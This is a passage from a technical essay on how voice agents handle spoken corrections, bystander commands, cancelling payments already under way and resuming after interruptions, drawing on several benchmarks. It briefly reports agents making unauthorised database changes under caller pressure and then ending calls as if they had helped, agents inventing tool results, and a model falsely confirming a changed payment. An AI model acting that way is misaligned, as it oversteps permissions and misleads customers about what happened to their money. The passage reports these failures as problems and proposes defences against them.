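| Sensitive for the action, strict for speech | £4.95 | £2.00 | £0.30 | **£7.25** |

If the agent uses only a strict detector, nearly all of the harm comes from the ten corrections it misses, while with only a sensitive detector, most of it comes from the agent repeatedly falling silent for no reason. Using each detector for the decision it suits avoids both problems.

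The same costs give a threshold for each decision. Let *r* be the probability that an overlap is a correction, *s* the cost of a false suspension and *C* the cost of a missed correction. Suspending is worthwhile when *r* × *C* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *s*, which means when

*r* > *s* / (*s* + *C*).

For the booking, the threshold for suspending the action is 0.5 / 200.5, or about one chance in 400. For a transfer whose errors cost £60 on average, it falls to about one in 12,000. In practice, any human voice should be enough to trigger a suspension. Stopping the agent's speech is worthwhile only when *r* is above 40%, because stopping unnecessarily costs two pence and failing to stop when needed costs three.

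The argument assumes that suspending an action does little harm, which isn't always true. If the agent is trying to get the last seat on a flight, a pause of a few seconds could lose it. Continuous noise is a bigger problem, because a television in the background could hold up a booking indefinitely. The agent needs a limit on how long it suspends an action, after which it asks the customer directly. It shouldn't go ahead by default at that point, because that is when it is least able to hear an objection.

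### Whose speech counts

If the agent asks, "Shall I send four hundred pounds to Dana?" and the customer's brother calls out "Yes!" from the sofa, the agent has received a well-timed confirmation from someone who isn't entitled to give it.

*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tests whether language models that take audio input distinguish a user's command from a bystander's. Its benchmark, VGBench, includes 400 speaker-switch pairs. In both versions of each pair, a synthetic voice sets up a task. The same voice then gives the command in one version, and a bystander's voice gives it in identical words in the other. The bystander sounds farther away and speaks after a 0.6-second gap. The model should call a tool for the user and stay silent for the bystander.

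Without special training, six models were bad at telling the user's commands from bystanders'. Kimi-Audio stayed silent for the most bystander commands, but that was only 14%, and it chose the right tool for only 53% of the user's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystanders'. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent for 7% of the bystanders' commands. The models recognised the commands well enough, but they responded in almost the same way whoever was speaking.

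Qwen3-Omni did much better after fine-tuning. It ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands it had not seen in training and still chose the right tool for every command the user gave close to the microphone. But it relied partly on distance, and stayed silent only 35–50% of the time when the bystander sounded as close as the user. A second version, trained on a better mix of distances and gaps, stayed silent 66–83% of the time in these cases, but chose tools less accurately on a separate test.

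An agent can also mistake the right person's self-talk for a command. VGBench has 223 recordings of people talking to themselves in words that resemble a command, such as plans, regrets and sarcastic remarks. The best untrained model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly stayed silent for 69% of them. The benchmark only checks which tool a model names, without running it, so it doesn't show how many of the errors would lead to a completed action.

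Since voice recognition is this unreliable, it makes sense to require less evidence to stop an action than to start one. Anyone's voice can suspend a payment, because a needless pause does very little harm. If the brother shouts "No, Dana!", he may well be right, and the agent can check with the customer. Only the customer should be able to release the payment or change the payee. When the agent can't tell who said "yes", it can ask the customer to confirm with a tap on their phone.

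Recognising the customer's voice doesn't establish what that customer is allowed to do or hear. Negi and colleagues found that only two of 26 benchmarks involving several people checked what had happened to external records, so there is little evidence about how often the wrong person's words lead to a real change.

Another voice in the room with the caller can be a warning sign. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) presents 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound of the call changes the correct action. It cites American guidance on elder fraud that treats a second voice coaching the caller as a red flag. A customer who says "yes, four hundred pounds" after someone whispers the amount has explicitly confirmed the payment, but a bank's agent should still hold it and pass the call to a member of staff.

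Callers can also put pressure on the agent. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a voice agent in simulated customer-service calls. They noticed that when a caller was insistent, the agent sometimes made an unauthorised change to the database, then ended the call as if it had helped. They describe this from their recordings without giving a rate, and suggest that emotional tone comes across more strongly in audio than in a transcript. On τ-Voice's tasks, the agent made wrong changes in 23% of cases before training and 10% after.

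In those calls the agent was talking to the right person and may have understood every word, so better detection of corrections or voices would not have prevented the change. The application's permission check has to block it, using rules that don't depend on how the request sounded.

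## Stopping, changing or reversing an action already under way

When a customer corrects the agent by saying "no, to Dana", the payment to Dan may already be on its way to the bank. Silencing the agent doesn't stop the payment, because speech and tool calls run separately. Published evaluations rarely check whether an interruption also stops the action. Negi and colleagues examined three reports on voice systems in detail and found that none measured the state of the task after an interruption.

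A customer who says "stop" may want the agent to be quiet, to end the call or to cancel the payment. *Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes a prototype phone assistant that has a separate control for each. Ending the conversation leaves tasks running, muting changes only the notifications, and cancelling requests that the task end. A spoken "stop" doesn't specify which of these the customer means, so the agent needs a default. If a payment is in progress, it is safer to treat "stop" as applying to both the speech and the payment, and then ask what the customer wants. A search can continue, because letting it finish does no harm.

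### What a correction can do in each state

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, defines a lifecycle for tasks that run in the background of a conversation. A task waits in a queue, runs, and ends as completed, failed or cancelled. When the voice model hands over a task, it receives an acceptance event, which confirms only that the handover worked. Interrupting the agent stops only its current reply, so cancelling the task requires a separate control event and confirmation from the executor, the program that does the work.

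The confirmation matters because some executors can't cancel anything. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source software that informed this design. Each backend connected to the software must declare whether it supports cancellation. If it doesn't, the work will finish even if the agent passes on the customer's "no".

Adding two states to Alibaba's five helps with payments. A task is "cancelling" from when the application asks the executor to stop until the executor responds, and its outcome is "unknown" if the connection breaks before the result arrives.

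| State | The payment to Dan | What the application can do after "no, to Dana" | What the agent can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | Still inside the application | Remove it and prepare a payment to Dana | "I haven't sent anything yet. Four hundred pounds to Dana?" |
| Running | With the bank, which hasn't accepted it | Send a cancel request, which may arrive too late | "Let me try to stop that." |
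| Cancelling | The bank hasn't answered the cancel request | Wait, and hold any payment to Dana | "I've asked the bank to stop it, and I'm waiting to hear." |
| Cancelled | The bank has confirmed that it stopped | Prepare a payment to Dana | "I stopped the payment to Dan." |
| Completed | Dan has the money | Offer a compensating action | "It's already gone to Dan." |
| Failed | The bank refused it | Find out why before trying Dana | "The payment to Dan didn't go through." |
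| Unknown | Nobody has told the application | Check the bank's records | "I can't tell yet whether it went to Dan." |

A task that fails partway may still have changed something. If an agent reserves a table and then fails to text the guests, the reservation still stands.

Alibaba's lifecycle is a sensible design, but the company hasn't yet tested it. Its experiment used simulated tools to compare ways of dividing 134 in-car tasks between the voice model and a background agent, and didn't test cancellation.

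Changing a running task is harder than cancelling it, because the application has to keep track of which version of the request is running. In Chen's prototype, each attempt keeps the version it started with. In one test, the user added a requirement while the first attempt was running. The system recorded this as version 2 but let the first attempt finish with version 1, then asked for confirmation before starting a second attempt. The user could therefore see that the system had recorded the change but not yet applied it.

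That works for a search or a draft. If a payment worked the same way, Dan would receive the money before anyone asked about Dana. When an action changes something outside the conversation, the application should try to cancel the old version and wait for the result before starting the new one.

If a customer changes Friday to Thursday, OpenAI's guide advises developers to use Thursday from then on and ignore results from the Friday request. That is enough if the agent was only looking up free appointments, but if it was booking one, ignoring the result would leave the customer with a Friday appointment they hadn't been told about. The guide therefore leaves cancellation to the backend, and says to confirm that it succeeded before telling the customer.

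### What current interfaces offer

Voice services differ in what they do when a customer speaks during a tool call. Deepgram sends the application a `FunctionCallCancelled` message identifying the call to abandon. It sends this when the customer resumes an unfinished turn or interrupts the agent after the turn has ended, but only for calls the application has already received.

The message is prompt and specific, but it doesn't show whether the booking has already happened. Deepgram also tells developers to send no result for a cancelled call. If the appointment went through before the message arrived, the application has to add that to the conversation some other way, or the agent will continue as if there were no appointment.

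Google's *Live API* reference describes a similar message that lists calls that should not have run, and says applications "may attempt to undo" any side effects. The documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, adds that the application needn't send results for these calls. Google sends the message only when someone interrupts the model's turn, so a developer shouldn't count on receiving one if the customer says "no, to Dana" while the model is silent.

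Google also lets developers choose whether the model waits for each tool. By default, calls are non-blocking, so the model keeps talking while the tool runs. With a blocking call, the model generates nothing more until it receives the result. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* recommends blocking calls for payments and bookings, so that the model can't announce an outcome before the tool returns it.

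If new user input arrives during a blocking call, Google's server cancels the call, and the documentation doesn't limit this to corrections. A customer who says "thanks" could therefore cancel the call for a payment that the bank is already processing. If the model then issues the call again, the customer might pay twice. Google Cloud warns that the backend must be idempotent, which means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once.

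GPT-Live instead leaves backend work running, and OpenAI lets the application decide whether to finish or cancel it. Even telling the voice model to stop speaking about a request doesn't cancel the work behind it. This prevents a stray "thanks" from cancelling a booking, but it also means that "no" won't cancel one unless the developer has written code for that.

NVIDIA's open model gives the customer the least control. According to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*, users can't interrupt while a tool is running. During that time, the agent speaks a message the developer wrote for that tool, such as "Sending that now." A customer who hears a wrong name in the message can't correct it until the tool finishes. A developer could run a separate speech detector on the microphone and connect it to the application's cancel function. This would also reduce reliance on the other services' messages.

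### The race to stop the payment to Dan

Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I send four hundred pounds to Dan?" The customer says "yes", and the application sends the payment. Then the customer realises the mistake and says "no, to Dana". The explicit confirmation didn't catch the mistake, and whether the payment can be cancelled now depends on the same three delays as with a hold window: the time to begin the correction, to detect it and to deliver the cancel request.

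The cancellation can succeed only if it arrives before the bank accepts the payment. In this illustrative example, the customer starts the correction 0.6 seconds after the application sends the payment, the cancel request takes 0.2 seconds to reach the bank, and the bank accepts the payment at 1.5 seconds. Actual times vary between banks.

The detection times are better supported. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports that, by default, the Pipecat toolkit stops the agent after 0.2 seconds of detected speech and the LiveKit toolkit after 0.5 seconds. An application could send its cancel request when the agent stops. Waiting for the whole correction takes longer, because the customer needs 0.8 seconds to say it and the recogniser may need another 0.3 seconds to transcribe it.

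| What triggers the cancel request | Detection time | Cancel request reaches the bank | Result | Latest start for a successful correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds of speech | 0.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds | In time, by 0.5 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds of speech | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds | In time, by 0.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| The whole correction, transcribed | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds | Too late, by 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

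Waiting for the agent to stop talking would be no faster than waiting for the transcript. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime took an average of 1.1 seconds to stop after an interruption, although OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took only 0.4 seconds.

An agent that reacts to any speech may cancel a payment because of a cough. It can't resume that payment, so it has to ask again and send a new one. If this takes customer time worth ten pence, and a wrong payment still costs £60 on average, cancelling is worthwhile whenever the chance that the sound is a correction is above about one in 600. For a restaurant booking where an error costs £2, the threshold is about one in 21, and it would be higher still if cancelling might lose the table. An early cancel request therefore suits payments better than bookings.

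All of this assumes that the bank accepts cancel requests. If it offers no way to withdraw an instant payment, a correction must come before the request leaves the application, and every correction in the table is too late. Splitting the tool into a prepare step and a commit step gives the customer a better chance of cancelling in time. Deng and colleagues do this for customer-service transactions. Their tool prepares the change, the task pauses while the voice agent gets the customer's decision, and only then does the tool commit the change. Until the tool commits it, the change can be cancelled without anyone else's cooperation.

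### When the cancellation loses

If the application waits for the whole correction, events run as follows:

| Time (seconds) | Customer | Application | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Has just said "yes" | Sends £400 to Dan | |
| 0.6 | Begins "no, to Dana" | | Checking the payment |
| 1.4 | Finishes | Transcribing | Checking the payment |
| 1.5 | Silent | Transcribing | *t*_commit: accepts the payment |
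| 1.7 | Silent | Sends the cancel request | |
| 1.9 | Silent | | Refuses to cancel |
| 2.1 | Silent | Receives the refusal | |

At 1.7 seconds, the agent can say "Let me try to stop that." It shouldn't say "No problem, I've changed it to Dana", although a model trained to be agreeable might well say that. At 2.1 seconds, once the outcome is known, the agent should say plainly, "I couldn't stop it. The four hundred pounds has gone to Dan. Shall I ask the bank to try to get it back?"

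This reply names the payee and the amount, and "try" avoids promising a refund that depends on Dan. It leaves paying Dana for a separate question because the customer wanted to spend £400 only once, and may not have another £400 to send before the first sum comes back. If the agent asked both questions together, a single "yes" wouldn't show which one the customer was answering.

Sometimes the bank doesn't answer the cancel request. The agent should then say so, and check the account before it sends anything to Dana. OpenAI similarly advises telling the customer when the outcome of any action is unclear, and offering a useful next step.

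### Offsetting an action that has gone through

Asking the bank to recover the money is a compensating action, an idea that comes from databases. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each one a compensating step (*C*₁, *C*₂ and so on) that offsets its effect. If the sequence has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ back to *C*₁.

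Compensation doesn't undo everything an action caused. If a customer cancels a reservation, the restaurant gets the table back, but it may already have turned another party away. Final actions, such as sending a text message, have no real compensation.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a table for eight o'clock, text two friends and order a taxi. The customer says "no, seven" when the first two steps are complete and the taxi request is still running. A strict reversal would go like this:

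1. Cancel the taxi, and wait for confirmation.
2. Text the friends to say that the plan is off.
3. Cancel the table.

That is the right order if the customer wants to cancel dinner. If the customer only wants to change the time, the agent would release the eight o'clock table before knowing whether seven is free, and the friends would get a cancellation followed by a new invitation. It would be better to cancel the taxi, book the table at seven, release the one at eight, and then send a single text with the new time. If seven is full, the customer still has the table at eight.

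The application can do this only if it knows which steps have taken effect. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Abort That Left the Side Effect Billable* (2026), an article on a software blog, recommends keeping a ledger with one entry for each side effect. The application writes the entry before making the call, so that a payment is on record even if the program crashes just after sending it, and updates the entry as the call progresses. After an interruption, it cancels whatever it has only prepared, compensates for whatever has gone through, and records whatever it can't undo so that the issue comes up in the customer's next session.

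A compensating action can be a mistake too, so the agent has to choose between acting, announcing and asking, as it would for any other action. For example, cancelling a flight might cost £80 when moving it to another day would cost £30.

### Preventing a second payment

An agent can make the same payment twice. Google Cloud warns that its model occasionally issues a duplicate function call before the first one has returned a result. A customer saying "hello?" during a silence can trigger this. Google suggests ignoring a duplicate while the original call is pending. That helps with repeated calls, but not when the bank makes the payment, its reply gets lost, and the agent tries again.

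For that, the application needs a request identifier:

1. When the customer approves the payment, the application creates an identifier and writes it in the ledger.
2. It sends the identifier to the bank with the payment.
3. If no reply arrives, it sends the same payment again with the same identifier.
4. The bank recognises the identifier and returns the original receipt without paying again.

Chen's prototype does this for a task-list service, and in a test, a duplicate request returned the original receipt. The prototype also handles changes to an account one at a time and checks for recent changes before submitting a new one. Another change could still occur in the short time between that check and the write to the outside service, and only the outside service can prevent this. The method also requires the bank to support identifiers.

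The identifier should belong to the customer's decision, since a duplicate tool call may arrive with a new number of its own. OpenAI recommends an operation ID for each action and a revision number for each change to the request. The harder part is knowing when to create a new one:

| Event | Identifier |
|---|---|
| The bank's reply gets lost and the application tries again | Keep |
| The model issues the same call twice | Keep |
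| The customer changes Dan to Dana while the payment is still in the queue | Either |
| The customer changes Dan to Dana after the payment has left | New |
| The customer says "send Dana another four hundred" | New |

Reusing the identifier from Dan's payment for the payment to Dana would be a serious error, because the bank might treat the new request as a repeat and return the receipt for Dan's payment. The agent would then wrongly tell the customer that Dana had the money. Blocking any payment that resembles a recent one is also unsafe, because the second £400 payment to Dana may be intentional.

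After a dropped connection, Google's sessions can't resume cleanly from a point where the model was executing a function call, so the application has to check its own records. After a restart, Chen's prototype marks tasks that were running as interrupted and doesn't repeat them automatically. Deng and colleagues keep separate records of doing a task and of announcing the result, so their system can repeat a lost announcement without repeating the work.

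### How five commercial agents handled changes

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on changes during execution. The team at Tencent, a Chinese company, tested five commercial agents on 140 cases each, using a simulated caller that timed its interventions to the tools' progress. The caller behaved as planned in 699 of the 700 conversations.

In 80 of the cases, the caller made five requests at once, and the tools took 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to handle them. In 20 of these cases, the caller changed nothing. In the other three groups of 20, the caller withdrew a request, added a sixth, or asked to hear one result first. The table shows how often each agent followed the change and how often it reported every result the caller still wanted. All figures are percentages of 20 cases, so one case equals five percentage points.

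| Agent | No change: all reported | Withdrawal: followed | Withdrawal: all reported | Addition: followed | Addition: all reported | Priority: followed | Priority: all reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live 1.0 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 75 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 75 | 95 | 80 |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80 | 85 | 65 | 100 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
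| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 40 |

GPT-Live reported the result of a withdrawn request in 12 of 20 cases, while the other agents did so in one to three. This is consistent with its backend continuing to work after the caller has changed the request. But the test counted a withdrawal as successful if the agent didn't mention the result, whether or not the tool had stopped, so the 95% for GPT-Realtime 2 doesn't show that it cancelled anything. Silence is the right response to a question the caller no longer cares about, but if a payment had gone through despite the withdrawal, a silent agent would pass this test and leave the customer unaware that the money had gone.

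Additions interfered most with the customer's other requests. The agents usually reported the new result, but on average they reported everything in 59% of cases, compared with 80% when there was no change. An agent that handles a correction well can still lose track of the customer's other requests.

GPT-Realtime 1.5 performed best overall and was the only agent that ran its tools one at a time. This meant an average wait of 37 seconds before a tool started, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the others. Running tools one at a time may also have made changes easier to handle, because some of the work was still in the queue when the caller spoke, but He and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

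Grok and Gemini sometimes invented results after a change, in some cases before the tools had finished. This is worse than leaving something out, because a customer who hears that a table is booked has no reason to check. For important actions, the application should therefore send a written receipt based on its own ledger, not on what the voice model says.

The agents did better when the caller only asked about progress during a 60-second task, and answered at least 92.5% of these questions. They had more trouble when the caller interrupted them as they read out a five-item report. The caller asked for a pause in 20 cases and asked a follow-up question in another 20. The agents had instructions to resume afterwards and finish the report.

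| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Items omitted | Resumed after a question | Items omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 8% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | 5% | 78% | 0% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 43% | 70% | 66% |

Every agent answered the follow-up question, but most then left out much of the report. GPT-Live was by far the best at finishing the report, but it took an average of 2.5 seconds to stop talking, the longest of the five. If the application in the payment example had waited that long for the agent to stop talking before trying to cancel the payment, its request would have reached the bank 1.8 seconds too late.

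These tests used clear English speech and mock tools with fixed running times. GPT-Live's scores depend partly on GPT-5.6-Terra, the backend model He and colleagues chose, and Google has since replaced Gemini 3.8 Live. Still, the omissions are large enough to affect how an agent should report a failed cancellation. If "I couldn't stop the payment to Dan" is the fourth item in a list and the customer asks a question during the second, four of these five agents might never mention the payment. The agent should report the failure first, and the application should keep it marked as unreported until the customer has heard the whole sentence.

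## Keeping track of what the user heard and resuming the task

An application can mark a failed cancellation as reported only if it knows that the customer heard the whole sentence reporting it. The conversation record may not show this, because a voice model generates speech faster than the application plays it. A model might take one second to produce a ten-second answer. If the customer interrupts after three seconds, the record contains seven seconds of speech that they never heard.

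*PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can occur when the model's record of the conversation includes speech the user hasn't heard. In the first, the assistant says that today will be sunny, and the model has already generated a sentence about rain tomorrow. The user interrupts before that sentence plays to ask, "Should I bring an umbrella?" and the assistant answers about tomorrow instead of today. In the second, more serious case, the assistant offers to book 10 a.m., but the model then changes the offer to 2 p.m. in speech that hasn't played yet. When the user says "OK" to 10 a.m., the system takes it as agreement to 2 p.m.

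Stopping the audio doesn't prevent either mistake, because the words the user didn't hear stay in the record. The user may object that they didn't hear that part, but the model can't determine which part they mean.

### What an early "yes" confirms

Suppose a customer asks to send Dana forty pounds and the agent mishears this as four hundred. It asks, "Shall I send Dana four hundred pounds?" The model finishes generating the question after half a second, but the audio takes longer to play. At 1.3 seconds, when only "Shall I send Dana" has played, the customer recognises the name and says "yes". The record shows a complete question about £400 followed by a "yes", and an application that relied on it would send £360 too much.

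The customer has confirmed the payee but not the amount. A "yes" can cover only what had played when the customer began to say it, since the agent's audio may run on for a moment while they speak. PACE includes a rule for this. Let *n* be the amount of audio played when the user starts speaking, *e* the point in the audio where a phrase ends, and *ε* an allowance for timing errors. The phrase counts as heard only if

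*e* + *ε* ≤ *n*.

If "Dana" ends at 1.1 seconds and the allowance is 0.1, the name counts as heard, because 1.2 is less than 1.3. The amount ends at about 2.2 seconds, so it doesn't. If the customer had said "yes" at 1.15 seconds, the name wouldn't count either.

Playback is still only a proxy for what the customer heard. They heard at most the words that played, and they may have missed some of those, perhaps because someone else was talking.

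The same problem affects consent to share information. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how voice agents recover from interruptions, includes a scripted call about disaster housing. The agent says it will ask during the call for the applicant's consent to share her contact details, but she interrupts before the words "with the inspector", so she doesn't know who would receive them. The agent's instructions handle this well because they require it to explain the sharing and ask for consent at a later stage, which it may never skip.

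For a payment, the simplest safe rule is to treat a confirmation question that didn't finish playing as never asked. The application then doesn't need to work out which words played before the interruption. The agent can ask again in a shorter form, such as "Four hundred pounds to Dana?", so the customer can correct the amount if they meant forty. Repeating the question takes two seconds of the customer's time, which is worth less than a penny at £15 an hour.

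### Matching the record to the playback

OpenAI's Realtime service can remove unplayed speech from the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, this happens automatically over WebRTC (used for calls in browsers) and SIP (used by internet phone systems). Over a WebSocket, a more general type of connection, the application must stop the audio and report how many milliseconds played. Without that report, the unheard words stay in the conversation.

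The service can't align audio and text precisely, so it doesn't provide a transcript of the part that played. A payment check that uses only the text therefore can't determine whether the customer heard the amount.

According to Wang and colleagues, Gemini Live cancels the rest of its reply after an interruption but keeps whatever it has already sent to the user's device. That can be more than the user heard. In the forum post *Livekit interrupt logic*, a developer compared the audio Gemini had sent with a recording of the call and found that the model's sentence continued well past the word where the caller's playback stopped.

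*Voice-Light*, a cascaded system that runs in a browser, adds the agent's words to the permanent conversation history only after they have played. Every 80 milliseconds, less than a typical syllable, the browser reports which audio it has played. The system puts words it generated but then cancelled in a diagnostic log instead.

When the user makes a sound, Voice-Light fades the agent's voice and pauses it within half a second, but keeps the rest of the reply. If the sound was a backchannel, the system resumes the same audio and adds no user turn to the history. It also treats a short sound it can't identify as a backchannel, so it could miss a mumbled "no." A pending payment therefore needs the more sensitive threshold described earlier. Voice-Light's tests consisted of three sessions by one operator and measured response times, not the accuracy of the history.

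PACE sits between the user's device and the voice model, and can work with models whose history the developer can't edit:

1. The server keeps a copy of the audio it sends. The browser attaches its playback position to each 100-millisecond slice of microphone audio.
2. When the user interrupts, the server looks up the position at the moment they began speaking. It cancels the reply, and the browser discards any audio beyond that point.
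3. The server holds the user's new speech while it repairs the history.
4. In a cascaded system, it cuts the text of the reply at the playback position. If it can't match text to audio reliably, it removes the unfinished reply or uses the method in the next step.
5. For a closed voice model, it plays up to the last five seconds of heard audio back into the model, followed by a recorded sentence explaining that this is what the user heard.
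6. It then releases the user's held speech.

Wang and colleagues tested the method for closed models on 108 interruptions. The assistant was reading out a list, such as fruits or the steps of a recipe, when a synthetic user cut in with a request about the current item. The comparison system cancelled the reply but didn't repair the history.

| Request | Correct with cancellation only | Correct with PACE |
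|---|---|---|
| "Tell me more about this one" | 1 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| "Tell me about the next one" | 22 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| "I didn't catch that, say it again" | 4 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| All | 27 of 108 (25.0%) | 104 of 108 (96.3%) |

The second row is the least reliable, because the automated judge had no access to the unplayed items and may have accepted answers that skipped one. The repair added about 59 milliseconds to replies after an interruption. Playing back ten seconds of audio instead of five lowered accuracy to 65.7%, perhaps because the model had more items to confuse.

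The improvement is too large to be chance, but the team designed the cases to expose the problem, so 25% isn't the accuracy to expect on ordinary calls. The test also covered only one voice model and didn't compare PACE with OpenAI's method of removing unplayed speech. PACE's design would block irreversible tool calls until the speech proposing them had played, but the team didn't test this. A developer can add the block in ordinary code, using the same playback reports.

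### What agents say after an interruption

Even with an accurate history of the call, an agent may not reply sensibly. IHBench tests this problem separately by giving each model a record that stops exactly where the user interrupted. Salimi and colleagues used language models to write 45 calls in ten fields, including healthcare, travel and financial services. In each call, the agent follows a fixed procedure, such as checking identity, confirming an address and booking a visit. The calls contain 428 interruptions of six types. The last column of the table below gives the range of pass rates for the OpenAI and Google models.

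| Interruption | Example | Cases | What the agent should do | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | "I'm not comfortable giving that out over the phone" | 105 | Acknowledge the concern and offer an alternative | 64–75% |
| Impatience | "Let's keep this quick, please" | 84 | Skip the explanation and move on | 48–69% |
| New detail or question | "I'll need this done before Friday" | 81 | Deal with it, then resume | 74–83% |
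| Change of topic | "Can you check my outstanding invoices?" | 73 | Answer briefly, then return to the task | 65–90% |
| Backchannel | "Mm-hm" | 60 | Continue from the exact point of the cut | 7–68% |
| Correction | "Use my work email instead" | 25 | Accept the new value, use it and continue | 52–76% |

Each reply received two scores. For task fulfilment, an automated judge compared it with a reply from GPT-4o Audio and chose the one that better achieved the next goal in the procedure, so 50% means parity with GPT-4o Audio. For recovery quality, the reply had to meet all of the two to four criteria written for that interruption. The team tested 17 configurations of OpenAI and Google models and 10 of open-weight models, including some that differed only in their reasoning settings.

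| Model | Task fulfilment | Recovery quality | Continued correctly after a backchannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 (medium reasoning) | **72.8%** | 62.4% | 19% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 65.4% | 65.5% | 13% |
| GPT Realtime | 59.7% | 68.0% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 58.6% | **70.4%** | **68%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (with reasoning) | 58.2% | 64.9% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 41.9% | 61.1% | 24% |

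GPT Realtime 2 was best at moving the task forward, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at recovering. Backchannels account for about seven points of Gemini 2.5 Flash's eight-point lead in recovery, because they make up 14% of the cases and it passed 49 percentage points more of them. On this evidence, a developer whose software already filters out backchannels would have little reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

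OpenAI's models continued correctly after a backchannel such as "mm-hm" in 7–31% of cases. Otherwise, they restarted the sentence, began a new one, or commented on the backchannel with a remark like "Glad you're following along!" Google's newer Gemini 3 models continued correctly in 13–32% of cases, compared with 62–68% for the 2.5 models, so an upgrade can make this worse. The application can avoid the problem by pausing the stored audio and then playing the rest, as Voice-Light does, so the model never has to reconstruct its own sentence.

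The results for corrections are much less certain. With 25 cases, the margins of error are 13 to 20 percentage points, too wide to rank the leading models. The cases also only covered users changing something they had said earlier, not users correcting an agent that had misheard them.

To check the automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the team scored the replies again with Gemini 3 Flash. The two models made the same decision 87% of the time on task fulfilment and 86% on recovery quality. Paid volunteers then rated five models' replies to 60 of the interruptions, giving 616 comparisons with the judge for each score. On task fulfilment, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a human rater 75% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On recovery quality, the rates were 71% and 73%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 between judge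 and human and 0.43 between humans on task fulfilment, and 0.41 and 0.40 on recovery quality.

The judge is therefore about as good as one more human rater, but human raters often disagree about whether a reply recovered well. The scores are steadier when averaged over many replies. Human ratings ranked the five models in the same order as the judge for recovery, and for task fulfilment only two adjacent models traded places. IHBench is sound evidence about which models resume better, but weaker evidence about any single reply. The benchmark also scores only the words of the reply, so an agent could pass while sending the wrong tool call.

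### Corrections that don't last

An agent can accept a correction and then fail to use it. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, interrupted four commercial voice models with new information in 200 conversations. The best, Grok, met every requirement in 48.5% of them. Across all four models, the failures fell into three main groups:

- In 182 cases, the model didn't apply the new information properly. One assistant acknowledged that the user was avoiding caffeine, then recommended a drink that contained it.
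- In 202 cases, the model lost a requirement it had been following before the interruption.
- In 131 cases, the model dealt with the interruption and dropped the original request.

The benchmark includes only conversations in which an automated check had flagged a failure, so these rates overstate how often ordinary calls go wrong. In a separate comparison of 48 conversations, the four models failed 92 times when the new information interrupted their reply and 55 times when it came after they had finished, so much of the difficulty comes from the interruption itself.

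Keeping track of changes over a longer conversation is harder still. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested five full-duplex models on details that the user had revised earlier in the session. The best model gave the latest value 25.5% of the time, and none included more than about 2% of the facts in a final summary. The benchmark scored answers by matching words, so it may have missed some correct paraphrases, and it didn't include GPT-Live or Gemini. But scores this low are a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for a payee's name.

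Li and colleagues also built a ledger that stores the details outside the model. When a user changes a value, the ledger marks the old one as superseded and gives the model only the active one. A later mention replaces a value only if it concerns the same item and a classifier judges it to be a complete update addressed to the agent. The ledger raised one model's accuracy on revised details from 4.1% to 8.7%, which is still very poor, partly because the model had to turn the stored value into a correct spoken answer. For a payment, the application can skip that step and fill in the tool call from the ledger.

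### Resuming after a correction

These failures suggest an order of work for the application and the agent:

1. **Accept the correction.** Replace the value, keep the old one as superseded, and don't ask the customer to justify the change.
2. **Update every dependent detail.** Look again at anything the agent chose, looked up or calculated from the old value.
3. **Say only what changed.** A few words show the customer that the correction arrived.
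4. **Reconfirm if the action changed materially.** A new payee, amount, account or date needs a new "yes". A corrected spelling in the payment reference doesn't.
5. **Return to the interrupted step.** The application should store this step, along with anything the customer hasn't heard, because most agents in Joi-Bench-Task left out much of a report after a follow-up question.

Suppose the customer once told the bank's agent to pay Dan from the joint account. The agent says, "Four hundred pounds to Dan, from the joint account as usual. What reference should I…" and the customer cuts in with "no, to Dana". No money has moved. One word has changed, but it affects most of the payment:

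| Detail | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Dan | Dana |
| Payee's bank details | Dan's | Dana's, from a new search |
| Amount | £400 | £400 |
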